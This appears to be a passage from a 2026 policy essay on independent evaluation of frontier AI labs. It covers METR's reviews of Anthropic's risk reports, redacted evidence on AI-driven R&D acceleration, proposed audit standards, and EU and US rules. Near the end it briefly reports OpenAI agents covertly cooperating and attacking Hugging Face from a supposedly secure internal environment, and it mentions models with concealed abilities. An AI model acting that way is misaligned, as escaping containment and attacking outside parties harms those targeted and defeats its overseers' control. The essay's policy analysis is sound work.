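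That mistake would barely change the statistics. If none of 16 randomly sampled staff says a model could replace a researcher, up to 17% of all staff might still say so, at 95% confidence. With 15 respondents, the figure is 18%. The bigger problem is that staff may be wrong about what the model can do, which a larger survey would not fix.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. This is a good argument for having outside evaluators run their own tests as well as read documents. Under the EU AI Act, a notified body that is dissatisfied with a provider's tests must run adequate tests itself, and it can refuse a certificate. METR can publish its criticism, but the developer decides what to do about it.

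### Anthropic's position

Anthropic does not appear to have published a point-by-point reply to the October review. In its own report, Anthropic acknowledges some of the weaknesses, including that models might have stronger concealed abilities than it believes and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

The company's broader answer is to give evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, argues that the company cannot make all the relevant information public because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would rather show that information to outsiders, who can then publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

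Six METR employees now have company equipment, desks and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. It has given up its veto over findings but can still require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides which passages fall into them. The comparison fits the employees' access but not their authority, because a bank cannot send its examiners away.

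Anthropic also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic had announced a partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's business clients, so Accenture's independence will be harder to show than METR's.

### A finding without most of its evidence

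In its next assessment, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training figures and interviews with researchers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate itself ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions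 about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

In informal polls, staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Brinsa points out that personal speed is different from the company's progress. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days may still wait a week for the training run.

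In its public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a factor of two. The company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. With uncertainty this large, no sensible decision rule would treat 1.97 as evidence that the true value is below two.

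METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If the rate has doubled and the causes simply add up, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, and other factors, such as hiring, would explain the rest. The pace could therefore have doubled without AI alone having doubled it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An early warning is much less useful if it arrives months late and only after an outsider has recalculated the figures.

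Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where the redactions mattered and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories move faster.

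It is reasonable to worry about helping rivals accelerate, since that would increase the danger being assessed, but this doesn't mean Anthropic should decide what to redact. A second evaluator could see the full evidence and report whether it reached the same conclusion, and someone without a commercial interest could settle disputes over redactions. Neither change would require the company to publish its training methods.

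### Proposals for common rules

These reviews had different terms. Anthropic had a veto over the text in October, which it didn't use. It had no veto in November, but it redacted most of the best evidence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has proposed a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. With a common minimum, readers would not have to study separate terms for every review, and developers would find it harder to find an evaluator that asks for less.

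*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much assurance an audit provides. The lead author works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. A level 1 audit examines particular systems for a limited time, with limited access. At level 4, the highest, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. This level is meant to be strong enough for states to rely on in a treaty.

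METR's October review would rank near the bottom of such a scale because it examined only one section of one document. Employee-like access could support a higher level, but only if evaluators can check the company's records against a source the company does not control. Otherwise, six people reading the files that staff choose to keep could still miss a deception. The scale is useful because "independently evaluated" can currently describe either a narrow review or one with employee-like access.

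Access and independence are not enough to make results comparable. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, argued in October that reviewers also need expertise suited to the system and consistent methods. She noted that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Two evaluators with equal access could therefore disagree about the same model because one built better software around it.

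Neither proposal specifies how much risk is acceptable. An audit at the highest level could establish with great confidence that a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the developer could still call that "low". Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators inside companies, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding would help, but governments would also have to set the limits on acceptable risk.

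### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later.

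The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but providers who sign its safety chapter must define the levels of risk they will accept, test their models against those levels and report to the AI Office. They must also engage independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. The code goes further than the Act's rules for CV-screening tools, which never require an outside assessor. But providers still choose the evaluator and set the acceptable level of risk, subject to the AI Office's supervision.

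By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. Providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance in the meantime, but only a harmonised standard would bring a presumption of conformity. Such a standard is probably years away, given how long the standards for high-risk systems have taken. The delay may be tolerable, because models could reach near-perfect scores on a test written into a standard today before the Commission cited that standard. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer cannot revoke this power.

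A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In the same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the government has created a licensing system in practice.

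*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating these models. The White House could keep the test questions secret, as NIST does with its face recognition images, and still publish which dangers it tests for, who makes the decision and what happens to a model that fails.

Even good tests can come too late. Hiscott and colleagues recount that in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an internal environment that was supposed to be secure. A review in the last 30 days before release would be too late for harm of this kind, because a company may already have used the model for months to write code and run experiments. Governments could instead set the review deadline from the date a developer gives a new model to most of its staff, which METR was able to obtain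 from Anthropic.
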